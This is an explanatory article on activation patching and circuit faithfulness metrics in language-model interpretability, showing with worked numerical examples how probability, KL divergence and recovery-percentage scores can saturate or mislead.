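# Saturation and faithfulness metrics in activation patching and circuit localization

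## What do activation patching and faithfulness scores measure?

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network produce a particular behaviour. A researcher runs the network on two closely matched inputs, copies some of the internal values (the activations) from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out the algorithms inside trained networks, and is mostly applied to language models. Once a researcher has picked out a set of parts, a faithfulness score measures how much of the behaviour remains when the activations of all the other parts are replaced with uninformative values.

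Activation patching and faithfulness evaluation each produce a score, and either score can saturate, meaning that it stops changing while the network continues to change. To see where this can happen, it helps to know how the scores are calculated, which takes a little background on the networks.

### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each token position then has its own running vector, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how each later part of the network reads from the stream and adds its output back in. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers, and it does no processing of its own.

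Two kinds of component write to the residual stream, attention heads and MLP layers. Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes weights over the current position and the earlier ones, gathers information in proportion to those weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and their outputs add up. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, which are small neural networks) handle each position separately and apply a nonlinear function to it, so doubling the input does not generally double the output. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads.

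After the last layer, the model converts the final vector at the last position into logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

P(token) = exp(logit of that token) / sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the probabilities, so they depend only on the differences between logits. For any two tokens, the ratio of their probabilities is exp(difference of their logits). This is one reason researchers often measure a behaviour by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer. At a logit difference of 0, the two answers are equally likely, and each unit increase multiplies the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 2.7.

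### Indirect object identification

The standard example in this literature is a simple task called indirect object identification (IOI). In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". Mary is the indirect object of the sentence, and John is the subject.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 sentences of this type, generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The right name had a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The mean logit difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The mean probability of the right name was only 49%, because the sentence could also continue with words like "the" or "his". Softmax spreads probability over the whole vocabulary, whereas the logit difference compares only the two names.

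To identify which parts of a model determine its output, researchers treat the network as a graph. The nodes are components such as attention heads and MLP layers, and an edge runs from one component to another when the output of the first feeds into the second. A circuit is a subset of these nodes or edges that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour.

Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which together detect the repeated name, steer attention away from it and copy the remaining name. They also identified the token positions at which each head matters, and the circuit includes only 1.1% of all head-position pairs. Both figures exclude the MLP layers, on which Wang and colleagues did not intervene. All twelve MLP layers therefore keep running when the 26 heads perform the task without the other heads.

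### The three runs

Activation patching needs a second prompt, matched to the first, on which the behaviour does not appear. Changing one word of the example above gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", for which the right continuation is "John". The original is the clean prompt and the altered one is the corrupted prompt. They have the same number of tokens, so each position in one has a counterpart in the other. The metric is always the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which should be positive on the clean prompt and negative on the corrupted one.

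Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out the procedure as three runs of the model:

1. Clean run: run the model on the clean prompt and store the activations.
2. Corrupted run: run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the metric.
3. Patched run: run the model on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the output of one chosen component with its stored clean value. Everything downstream recomputes from the altered stream. Record the metric once more.

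If the metric moves towards "Mary" in the third run, the clean activation of that component carries information that affects the choice of name. The researcher then repeats the third run for each of the other components. Covering every head in GPT-2 small takes 144 patched runs for each pair of prompts, and researchers usually average over many pairs. In their IOI experiments, Zhang and Nanda averaged over 500 prompts and counted a head as detected when its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean effect. The result of such a sweep is a localization, a claim that the behaviour depends mainly on certain components, layers or positions.

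Putting clean activations into the corrupted run is called denoising. In noising, the researcher stores the activations from the corrupted run, runs the model on the clean prompt with one component overwritten by its corrupted value, and measures how much of the behaviour disappears. Denoising tests whether a component's clean activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) describes noising as the current default for measuring how much a component matters. The two methods can give different results for the same head because the rest of the network is in its corrupted state in denoising and its clean state in noising.

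The corrupted prompt needs to be chosen as carefully as the patching direction. A component whose activation is the same on both prompts cannot show any effect, because the patch replaces a value with itself. For instance, both sentences above call for a name, so patching will not detect a component that only registers "a name comes next", however important it is to the model's output. Wang and colleagues used a different corruption that keeps the sentence template but fills it with three unrelated names. No name is then repeated and there is no right answer, so one would expect the metric to be near zero, whereas it is clearly negative on the swapped-name prompt.

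### The recovery fraction

The raw result of a patch is a change in logits. To say whether that change is large, researchers usually divide it by the gap, which is the metric on the clean run minus the metric on the corrupted run. This gives the recovery fraction:

recovery fraction = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose that the metric is 3 on the clean run and −3 on the corrupted run, so that the gap is 6. Denoising one head brings the metric up from −3 to −1.5. Then we have:

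(−1.5 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 1.5 / 6 = 0.25

The head has restored a quarter of the gap. "John" is still the more likely name in the patched run. In this example, the two names are equally likely at 0.5, so the answer flips only above that point. A fraction of 0 means that the patch did not change the metric, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean behaviour. Zhang and Nanda note that the normalized value typically falls between 0 and 1. It can also fall outside that range: a patch that lowers the metric to −3.6 scores −0.1, and one that raises it to 3.6 scores 1.1.

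For noising, the corresponding quantity is the fraction of the gap lost, (clean − patched) / (clean − corrupted). If corrupting the same head in the clean run lowers the metric from 3 to 2.4, the loss is 0.6 / 6 = 0.1. The same head can therefore score 0.25 under denoising and 0.1 under noising, with both calculated correctly.

### The faithfulness of a circuit

A sweep over single components suggests which ones might belong in a circuit. Testing the whole circuit calls for a larger intervention, in which the researcher leaves the circuit alone and replaces everything outside it. Replacing a component's activation in order to remove its contribution is ablation, and there are three common choices of replacement:

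- Zero ablation puts in zeros.
- Mean ablation puts in the component's average activation over a set of prompts.
- Resample ablation puts in the activation that the component had on some other prompt, often the corrupted one.

Wang and colleagues object to replacing activations with zeros because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the average activation as a built-in constant. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains that the other two methods delete only the information that varies from prompt to prompt and preserve what stays constant, such as the grammar of the sentence. The choice of method can change a circuit's score considerably.

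Components inside the circuit compute as usual, but their inputs now come partly from the replacements, so their activations differ from those in the intact model. This point is central to the critique of these scores in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The experiment measures how well the circuit performs when the rest of the model has been altered.

There are several formulas for turning that performance into a score. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, use this one:

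faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit))

Here m is the metric, normally the logit difference, and the empty circuit is the model with every component ablated. The formula has the same form as the recovery fraction. If the replacements all come from the corrupted prompt, the empty circuit is effectively the corrupted run, so the denominator is the gap and the score is the fraction of the gap that remains after noising everything outside the circuit at once. Researchers regularly use this ratio, for example with resample ablation in *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) and with mean ablation in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026).

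In the earlier example, m is 3 for the full model and −3 for the empty circuit, so a circuit that reaches 2.4 has a faithfulness of 0.9. A score of 1 means the circuit and the full model have the same logit difference, although the rest of their outputs may differ. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the empty one.

A faithfulness score above 1 means that the circuit produces a larger logit difference than the full model. This can happen if the circuit leaves out components that push the output away from the right answer. In GPT-2 small, for example, Wang and colleagues found heads that reliably lower the logit of the correct name. A negative score means that the circuit's logit difference is below even that of the empty baseline, so the remaining components push the output towards the wrong answer.

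Mueller and colleagues argue that whether a score of 1.1 is better than 0.9 depends on the researcher's goal. Researchers looking for the components that help with a task can treat higher scores as better, while those trying to explain everything the model does on the task, including the parts that hurt performance, should want a score as close to 1 as possible. The benchmark therefore reports a separate measure for each purpose.

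A published percentage may also come from a different formula. The best-known figure in the field, the 87% faithfulness of the IOI circuit, doesn't subtract the empty circuit's metric. Wang and colleagues found that the circuit's mean logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, and 3.10 / 3.56 is 87%. With this formula, a score of 0 means that the circuit favors neither name on average, and a negative score means that it favors the wrong one. The two formulas agree when the empty circuit's logit difference is zero. If it had been 0.5, the baseline-subtracted score would have been 2.60 / 3.06, or 85%, and the discrepancy grows as the empty circuit's metric moves further from zero. Other papers don't divide at all. Vaidvanathan and colleagues, for example, define faithfulness as the difference between model and circuit, so 0 is the perfect score.

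### Where saturation can enter

A change in the network can fail to show up in these numbers at three places, one of which is the output metric. Besides the logit difference, researchers use the probability of the right answer or the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The probability can miss a change because it cannot rise above 1, however far the logits move.

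Another is the model's internal computation. A patched activation's effect may pass through many MLP layers, further attention heads with their own softmaxes, and normalization steps that rescale the residual stream before reaching the logits. Other heads may also be able to do the same job as the one under study.

Researchers can compute faithfulness for circuits of increasing size and plot the results as a curve. Mueller and colleagues do this at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges up to all of them. The curve can climb quickly and then flatten. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares a standard model with an adversarially trained one on indirect object identification (IOI). The standard model's curve levels off at 85–90% faithfulness, and closing the remaining gap takes a much larger circuit.

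## How does a saturated output metric distort a localization?

The easiest kind of saturation to see happens at the very end, when a researcher turns the logits into a score. Suppose a model can give only two answers. Softmax then reduces to the sigmoid function, and the probability p of the right answer depends only on the logit difference d:

p = sigmoid(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

At a logit difference d of 0, the probability is 0.5. Raising d to 2 brings it to 0.881, a gain of 38 percentage points. Raising d from 2 to 4 adds 10 points, from 4 to 6 adds 1.6, and from 6 to 8 adds 0.2. The curve also flattens at the bottom. At d = −8 the probability is 0.0003, so lowering d further can hardly reduce it.

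### Shares that don't add up

In a hypothetical network, the logit difference d is 0 on the corrupted run and 8 on the clean run. Three components, A, B and C, add 4, 2 and 2 to d. Because the contributions add without redundancy or interaction, any distortion must come from the metric. Measured in logit difference, denoising A recovers 50% of the gap between the runs, and denoising B or C recovers 25%.

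In probability, the gap runs from 0.5 to 0.9997. Denoising A alone raises p to 0.982, so we have:

(0.982 − 0.5) / (0.9997 − 0.5) ≈ 0.96

Denoising B alone raises p to 0.881, which closes 76% of the gap, and C does the same. The fractions for A, B and C sum to about 249%. Each patch starts from the steep part of the curve, so any one of them alone closes most of the gap. A also looks only slightly more important than B (96% against 76%), although it contributes twice as much to the logits.

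Noising starts from the flat end of the probability curve. Corrupting A in the clean run takes d from 8 to 4 and p from 0.9997 to 0.982, a loss of 3.5% of the probability gap. Corrupting B loses 0.4%. The three losses sum to less than 5%, so a researcher looking only at these numbers might conclude that the behaviour has no important components, even though corrupting all three together destroys it. The contrast between components is now too large, with A's loss about eight times B's.

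These percentages are correct, and restoring A alone does bring the probability of the right answer back to 98%. But "96% of the gap" does not measure A's share of the mechanism. If the whole gap fit on the steep, nearly straight part of the curve, the two metrics would almost agree. At d = 8 the slope of the curve has fallen from 0.25 to 0.0003, so gradient-based estimates also have very little signal there.

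Real models reach the flat region of the sigmoid. *Distilled Circuits* (2025) compares GPT-2 with DistilGPT2, a smaller model trained to imitate it, on the task of continuing a sequence of numerals. The mean logit difference was 6.12 in GPT-2 and 3.75 in DistilGPT2. Ablating everything outside the extracted circuit lowered it by 19% in GPT-2 and 20% in DistilGPT2. Passing these means through the sigmoid gives probabilities that fall from 99.8% to 99.3% in GPT-2 and from 97.7% to 95.3% in DistilGPT2. This conversion is rough because it treats every prompt as average and ignores all other tokens, but on that scale DistilGPT2's loss is about five times GPT-2's.

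### How averaging can reverse a ranking

On a single prompt with two possible answers, a higher logit difference always means a higher probability, so switching between the two metrics can change the distances between components but not their order. When the metrics are averaged over prompts, the order can change too.

Suppose that the logit difference d is 0 on every corrupted prompt. Component A adds 8 to d on half of the prompts and nothing on the rest, while component B adds 3 on all of them. A ranks first by mean logit difference, with 4 compared with 3 for B. In probability, A gains 0.4997 on half of the prompts, for an average of 0.25, while B gains 0.45 on every prompt, so B ranks first.

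Suppose component A adds 8 to the logit difference on half of the prompts and nothing on the rest. Its mean gain in probability is 0.25, the same as for a component that adds just 1.1 on every prompt. Adding 80 instead of 8 would not raise A's score, because the probability is already close to 1 on the prompts where A acts. Mean logit difference has the opposite weakness, because a few prompts with huge effects can determine most of the average. Which component matters more depends on whether the researcher cares about the total effect on the logits or the number of prompts the component helps with. You can't tell from either average that A does nothing on half of the prompts without looking at the effects prompt by prompt.

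### Where each metric is flat

The table applies the most common other output metrics to the three-component example. KL divergence here means the divergence of the patched output from the clean output, and a tie between the two answers counts as a miss for accuracy.

| Metric | Denoising A | Denoising B or C | Sum of all three | Noising A | Where the metric barely moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
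| Logit difference | 50% | 25% | 100% | 50% | Nowhere in this example |
| Probability | 96% | 76% | 249% | 3.5% | Near 0 and near 1 |
| Log-probability | 97% | 82% | 261% | 2.6% | Near a probability of 1 |
| KL divergence | 98% | 82% | 262% | 2.4% | Near the clean output |
| Accuracy or rank | 100% | 100% | 300% | 0% | Everywhere except where two answers swap places |

Log-probability, the logarithm of p, has no floor, so it remains sensitive when the right answer is very unlikely. Moving d from −8 to −4, for instance, raises it by almost exactly 4. But it flattens at the top just as probability does, and in this example its shares are, perhaps surprisingly, slightly worse than probability's.

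KL divergence has a minimum of zero, which it reaches when the patched output matches the clean one. Near that minimum, it grows roughly with the square of the change in logits, so it understates small effects relative to larger ones. If the right answer has a probability of 0.9, a patch that shifts the logit difference by 0.1 produces a divergence of about 0.00045. A shift of 0.01 is ten times smaller but produces a divergence a hundred times smaller.

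Scores this small are close in size to the computer's rounding error. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, measured how this affects circuit discovery. They ablated edges one at a time, scored each edge by the KL divergence, and counted a score as wrong if it was negative, which is impossible for a true KL divergence, or off by more than 10%. At the default 32-bit precision, 19% of the scores were wrong for IOI in GPT-2 small and 59% for IOI in GPT-2 medium. The figure was 46% for the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year.

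The errors were mostly in scores below about one in a million, and the 1,000 highest-scoring edges were correct in all three settings. The errors can still change which weak edges pass a low cutoff. At 16-bit precision, however, only 38% of the 1,000 highest-scoring edges in GPT-2 medium were correct. Computing the divergence directly from the logits instead of from rounded probabilities restored 99.9% of them.

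KL divergence can also become infinite if rounding turns a token's probability into exactly zero. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports this problem for the small model Pythia-160M and therefore uses logit and probability differences for its main results. The KL experiments that did run gave qualitatively similar results.

Accuracy and rank (the position of the right answer in the model's list of guesses) are flat almost everywhere and then jump. If three components each supply a third of what the right answer needs to overtake the wrong one, patching them in one at a time leaves accuracy unchanged, and none of them appears to matter. If two of the three are already in place, patching in the last one changes the answer, and it appears to be responsible for the whole effect.

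Accuracy can also hide an effect that is too large. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, studied methods that learn which part of a model's internal state to copy between runs. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, on movie-review prompts, copying a single learned direction of the last internal state shifted the log odds of the two answers three times as far as copying that entire state. Both interventions get the same accuracy score on every pair of prompts where copying the entire state already flips the answer.

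### Zhang and Nanda's comparison

Much of the current preference for logit difference goes back to a comparison by Zhang and Nanda, released in 2023 and formally published in 2024. All their experiments used denoising. They corrupted prompts either by replacing key tokens with similar ones (for example, "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum") or by adding random noise to those tokens' embeddings.

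Zhang and Nanda tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". An influential hypothesis held that models retrieve such facts at the last token of the subject, so they patched MLP outputs at every position, five neighbouring layers at a time, and compared the total effect at the last subject token with that at the middle subject tokens. With token replacement, the last token's effect was 4.33 times as large in probability but only 1.22 times as large in logit difference. With random noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the choice of metric changed which position had the greater effect.

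The experiment doesn't establish whether the sigmoid caused this. On these prompts, the model gave the right answer an average probability of 49%, far from saturation, while the mean logit difference was 6.85, or odds of over 900 to 1 against the paired wrong answer. Much of the remaining probability therefore went to tokens that the logit difference leaves out. Probability and logit difference differ in both the shape of the curve and the tokens they include, and either difference could change the measured effect of one position relative to another.

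The IOI experiments show saturation more clearly, at the bottom of the probability scale. In GPT-2 small, the two heads that suppress the correct name are 10.7 and 11.10 (layer, then head, counting from zero). When Zhang and Nanda swapped the repeated name, they detected the same five helpful heads with logit difference, probability and KL divergence. They also detected both suppressive heads with logit difference and KL divergence, but only 10.7 with probability.

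In the corrupted run, the original right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. The detection cutoff of two standard deviations was −0.027. Head 11.10 scored −0.022, so it missed the cutoff even though patching it removed nearly three quarters of the remaining probability. Random noise left the right name at 0.13, which was high enough for both heads to be detected.

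Zhang and Nanda then deliberately worsened the floor effect by switching to the corruption with three unrelated names. The original correct name now had a probability of 0.0005, and neither suppressive head was detectable using probability, though both were still detectable using logit difference.

Probability can miss helpful components too. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the first two names with random ones and kept the original third, logit difference identified all three name movers (the heads that copy the right name to the output) and both suppressive heads. Probability identified only one name mover. KL divergence identified all three name movers but neither suppressive head, so it isn't a reliable substitute for finding suppression.

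Two other tasks, both with token replacement, showed a similar pattern. In a four-layer model completing the documentation of a Python function, patching detected seven heads at particular positions with logit difference, three with KL divergence and two with probability. On the greater-than task, it detected five helpful heads with logit difference and three of those five with probability. One of the two heads missed with probability, 6.9, appears in circuits that other researchers found with more elaborate methods.

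Detecting more heads is not necessarily better, since nobody has a verified list of the right ones. Zhang and Nanda also computed the two-standard-deviation cutoff separately for each metric, so a metric that gives one head an enormous score raises the cutoff for all the other heads. Some findings hardly depend on the metric. For example, the two heads with the largest effects in the Python task were detected under every metric and both kinds of corruption. The metrics disagree mostly about weaker and suppressive components, in models of at most 6 billion parameters.

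Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference and generally advise against probability. Besides the floor effect, their reason is that logit difference controls for heads that raise the logits of all names equally. Such a head makes "Mary" more probable, but it doesn't help the model choose between "Mary" and "John". Subtracting one logit from the other cancels its contribution.

This advice has held up fairly well. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes logit difference as generally recommended, both for the reason just given and because it is linear in the residual stream. It also notes that different combinations of corruption method and metric find different sets of IOI heads, and that no combination recovers the full known circuit. A single sweep can therefore miss heads even with a better metric.

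The choice of metric sometimes makes little difference. *Weight Patching* (2026) mapped the important heads and MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B on one task, once with KL divergence and once by how closely an internal vector matched a reference, and the two maps were nearly identical. The comparison is visual and leaves out logit difference, so it provides little evidence about suppressive heads, but it shows that strong components can stand out under very different metrics.

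### The case for probability

Users see text sampled from the model's probabilities, and a large change in logits can leave that text unchanged. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding a vector to a model's activations multiplied the odds of long-term options over short-term ones by about 3.4. Multiplying the odds by 3.4 raises an answer's probability from 50% to 77%, but it raises a probability of 99.9% only to 99.97%, a change no user would notice.

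The difference shows up in experiments on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number (the anchor) to pull an estimate towards itself. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with nine numerical options, preceded by a sentence containing an anchor. Their localization metric was the logit of the correct option minus the logit of the option matching the anchor. Before localizing, they checked this metric against behaviour, measured by how far the average answer moved across the range of options.

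The logit difference fell in all four models, as expected, but its correlation with the behavioural shift ranged from 0.75 down to 0.18. With high numbers, the logit difference fell by 0.31 in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and by 1.41 in the instruction-tuned version, yet the average answer moved by 4.2% of the range in the base model and by only 2.3% in the tuned one. A more confident model would behave this way, because its logits can move a long way over the flat part of the curve with little effect on its answers. Owusu and colleagues didn't test that explanation, and the options outside the chosen pair could also be responsible.

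Probability has a more practical advantage when a question has many right answers. In the greater-than example, any two-digit number above 45 is correct. *Beyond Patching* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all admissible answers and subtracts the total for the inadmissible ones. Each total is the chance that the model outputs one of those answers, which would not be true of a sum of logits. The score always lies between −1 and 1, which makes it easier to compare across prompts but also makes it saturate.

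### What logit difference leaves out

Logit difference compares only two tokens, so it can rise without the correct answer becoming more likely. Suppose that in the corrupted run "John" has a probability of 60% and the correct answer, "Mary", has 3%, for a logit difference of about −3. A patch then disrupts the model so much that both names fall to 1%, which raises the logit difference to 0. If the clean value is 3, this patch has a recovery fraction of 0.5, even though "Mary" has become less likely and the model now rarely produces either name.

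One remedy is to compare the right option with more than one alternative. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) compares the change in the right option's logit with the change in the mean logit of all four options, and separately checks whether the right option ranks first. Using the mean gives some credit to a component that lowers the logits of several wrong options, whereas a comparison with a single wrong option could miss that effect.

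Using logits is not enough without the subtraction in logit difference. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) introduces a method that traces a model's logits, before softmax, back to its components. According to the paper, this design misses suppressive mechanisms such as the two IOI heads above. This is a limitation of the tracing method, and Zhang and Nanda found the same heads by patching with logit difference.

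Logit difference is not perfectly linear either, because the model normalizes the final vector before computing the logits, essentially by dividing it by its own size. Logit difference is linear in the residual stream only while that size stays fixed. If a patch makes the final vector 25% longer without changing the part that separates "Mary" from "John", the logit difference drops by a fifth, say from 5 to 4.

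Some models compress the logits directly. Google's Gemma-2 passes each final logit o through a soft cap, 30 × tanh(o/30), which keeps it between −30 and 30. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the raw logits of the two answers typically had a magnitude of roughly 42, about 1.4 times the cap constant, where the cap's slope is only about 0.22. Raw logits of 44 and 40, for example, become 26.97 and 26.10, so their difference shrinks from 4 to 0.87.

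To measure the effect of the cap, Tanyel and Ayvaz removed it from Gemma-2 without changing the weights or internal states. The median error of a straight-line estimate of the total effect fell from about 6% to about 3%, in line with the other large model families they tested. The cap affected harder predictions more. Tanyel and Ayvaz's formula for the largest effect that any single direction could produce had a median error of 28% in Gemma-2, against 2.1–5.6% in models without a cap. Gemma-2's final normalization contributes to the problem by pushing the logits to larger magnitudes, where the cap is flatter.

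All of these scores come from the same output logits, so recording several of them takes almost no compute compared with running the model. The separate log-probabilities of the two answers are especially useful because they show when a patch has merely broken the model. For Gemma-2, the logits from before the cap are also worth storing. Accuracy is a reasonable final check that the model still gets the answer right with a finished circuit, but it is a poor guide while the researcher is searching for components that each contribute a little.

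## When does a recovery percentage mislead?

Logit difference avoids most of the distortion at the output, but researchers usually divide a patch's effect on it by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. The resulting percentage can be large because the effect is large or because the gap is small.

### Two ways to average

Suppose a researcher denoises the same head on two prompts and measures the logit difference each time:

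| Prompt | Gap | Effect of the patch | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 500% |

To get a single number for the head, the researcher can average the two percentages:

mean of ratios = (0.5 + 5) / 2 = 2.75, or 275%

Or the researcher can add up the effects and the gaps before dividing, which gives the same result as dividing their means:

ratio of means = (5 + 0.5) / (10 + 0.1) ≈ 0.54, or 54%

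The mean of ratios is the average fraction of the gap that the patch recovers per prompt, with every prompt counting equally. The ratio of means is the share of the total gap that the patch recovers across the dataset. It weights each prompt by its gap, so prompt 2 has only 1% of the weight.

The recovery on prompt 2 may be accurate. The gap is small whenever the contributions to it nearly cancel. For example, if this head adds 0.5 and the other components subtract 0.4, restoring the head alone does recover five times the gap. But the mean of ratios depends heavily on the exact size of such a small gap. If the second gap were 0.2 and the patch had the same effect, the mean would drop from 275% to 150%. If the gap were −0.1, meaning the model did slightly worse on the clean prompt than on the corrupted one, the mean would be −225%. The ratio of means stays between 53% and 56% in all three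 cases.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* favours the ratio of means. Circuit discovery methods score each edge by adding up its effects over all prompts, so it makes sense to judge the resulting circuit by the total as well. The paper also argues that extreme scores on small-gap prompts are artifacts of the metric and don't indicate major defects in the circuit. This seems right for a circuit meant to explain a whole dataset, but it is less helpful for understanding the model's answer to one prompt. The ratio of means can also mislead when gaps of opposite sign cancel. For example, gaps of 10 and −9.9 again give a total of only 0.1.

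How often a recovery percentage misleads depends on the dataset. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) looked for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single question. On the IOI sentences, which researchers designed to produce a clear gap, faithfulness mostly stayed between 0 and 1. On astronomy questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, faithfulness swung widely from one circuit size to the next, even when averaged over all 152 questions.

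### Scores above 100%

A score above 100% can mean that the circuit is missing a suppressive component. If a model has two helpful heads that each add 4 to the logit difference and a suppressive head that subtracts 4, the gap is 4. A circuit with both helpful heads but not the suppressive one scores 8 / 4 = 200%. More worryingly, a circuit with just one helpful head scores exactly 100%, although it leaves out two of the three heads that matter. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) warns that finding half of the positive components and none of the negative ones can look like full recovery.

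Single-component scores can also add up to more than 100% when components overlap. If two heads each close 80% of the gap when patched alone, their scores sum to 160%, but patching both cannot close 160% of the gap if they supply the same information. A sum above 100% doesn't prove overlap, though, because a probability metric can inflate the scores of independent components.

*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), a study of refusal and sycophancy, describes values above 100% as overshoot and reports them without clipping. It counts a circuit as faithful if it recovers at least 85% of the gap. Taken literally, that rule has no upper limit, so a circuit at 180% would pass and one at 70% would fail, even though the one at 70% is closer to the full model.

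The meaning of 100% also varies between papers. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) measures the fractional decrease in logit difference, which reaches 100% when the two names in an IOI sentence are equally likely. If the logit difference is 3 on the clean run and −3 on the corrupted run, a patch that moves it from 3 to −3 scores 200% on this measure, but 100% as a fraction of the gap between the two runs.

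An average above 100% does not guarantee that the patch makes the model prefer the other name on most prompts, contrary to the paper's claim. If one prompt in five scores 500% and the others score 10%, the average is 108%, but the preference has flipped on only a fifth of the prompts.

### Scores below zero

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) present CircuitKIT, a software library for finding and testing circuits, in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. In one test, they isolated an IOI circuit in Llama-3.2-1B by replacing everything outside it with zeros. The logit difference was 1.69 in the full model and −0.57 in the isolated circuit, for a faithfulness of −0.35. In another test, on a circuit for refusing harmful requests in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the same kind of ablation pushed the refusal metric below its value for harmless requests,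 for a score of −2.61.

Clamping a score to between 0 and 1 can hide that a circuit favours the opposite of the behaviour it is meant to reproduce. Many researchers would prefer a score in that range, and clamping is the simplest way to get one, turning negative values into 0 and values above 1 into 1. Both of these circuits would then score 0, even though the isolated refusal circuit favoured compliance over refusal, which is important to know before building an intervention on it.

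A score can be negative even when the model's preference hasn't reversed. If the logit difference is 5 on the clean run, 2 on the corrupted run and 1 for the circuit, faithfulness is −0.33, but the circuit still favours the right answer. You need the raw values to tell whether the preference has reversed.

Sometimes even the two logits in a logit difference have to be examined separately. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) studies prompts that give a familiar word a new meaning, and compares the logit of the answer that fits the new meaning with the logit of the answer that fits the familiar one. The experiment patched activations at three positions, then replaced the activation at one of them with the activation from a different item. Recovery fell in all 142 item-model combinations, and mean recovery after the replacement was negative in all five models.

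The swap lowered the new answer's logit by a further 6.3 to 15.1, compared with only 2.1 to 2.7 for the familiar answer. It did not bring back the familiar meaning, since the familiar answer's logit fell under every version of the patch, including the one that worked. The patch failed because it removed support for the right answer, which could not be seen from the recovery percentage alone.

### A perfect score from an imperfect circuit

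Errors above and below 100% can cancel. If a circuit scores 130% on half of the prompts and 70% on the rest, the mean is:

0.5 × 1.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 1

A mean recovery of 100% can hide large errors on individual prompts. If a circuit recovers 70% on half the prompts and 130% on the other half, the mean is 100%, although every prompt is off by 30 points. The ratio of means is also 100% if the gap between the clean and corrupted runs is the same for every prompt. Averaging each prompt's absolute distance from 100% reveals the 30-point error. A histogram of the individual scores would also reveal it, and would show whether the two halves correspond to, say, different sentence templates.

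### Equal percentages, unequal effects

A recovery of 50% is 5 logits when the gap is 10 and 0.05 logits when the gap is 0.1. The first multiplies the odds of the right answer by about 150 and the second by about 1.05. Two heads can therefore have identical bars in a chart of recovery percentages even though one barely affects the output. Papers should report raw effects alongside percentages, because readers can calculate whichever score they prefer from the clean, corrupted and patched values but can't work out those values from a percentage alone.

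Raw effects can also mislead, because they are comparable only in the same units. In *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026) patched models that judge whether two passages have the same author. One model averages each passage's token vectors before comparing passages, and another compares the passages token by token. Restoring a layer changed the averaging model's score by about an order of magnitude less than the other model's.

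Kulumba and colleagues attribute this to the averaging, which compresses the passage so heavily that one layer hardly moves the mean. The scale of the scores could also explain part of it. The paper defines the averaging model's score as a single cosine similarity, which cannot exceed 1, and the token-by-token score as a sum of one cosine similarity per token, over passages of about 130 tokens. Dividing by the gap would remove this difference in scale, which is a good reason to report both numbers.

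### Areas under the faithfulness curve

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark of Mueller and colleagues replaces the score of a single circuit with two areas. Let f(k) be the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a proportion k of the model's edges. Then:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, so 0 is best. The benchmark approximates both from its ten circuit sizes.

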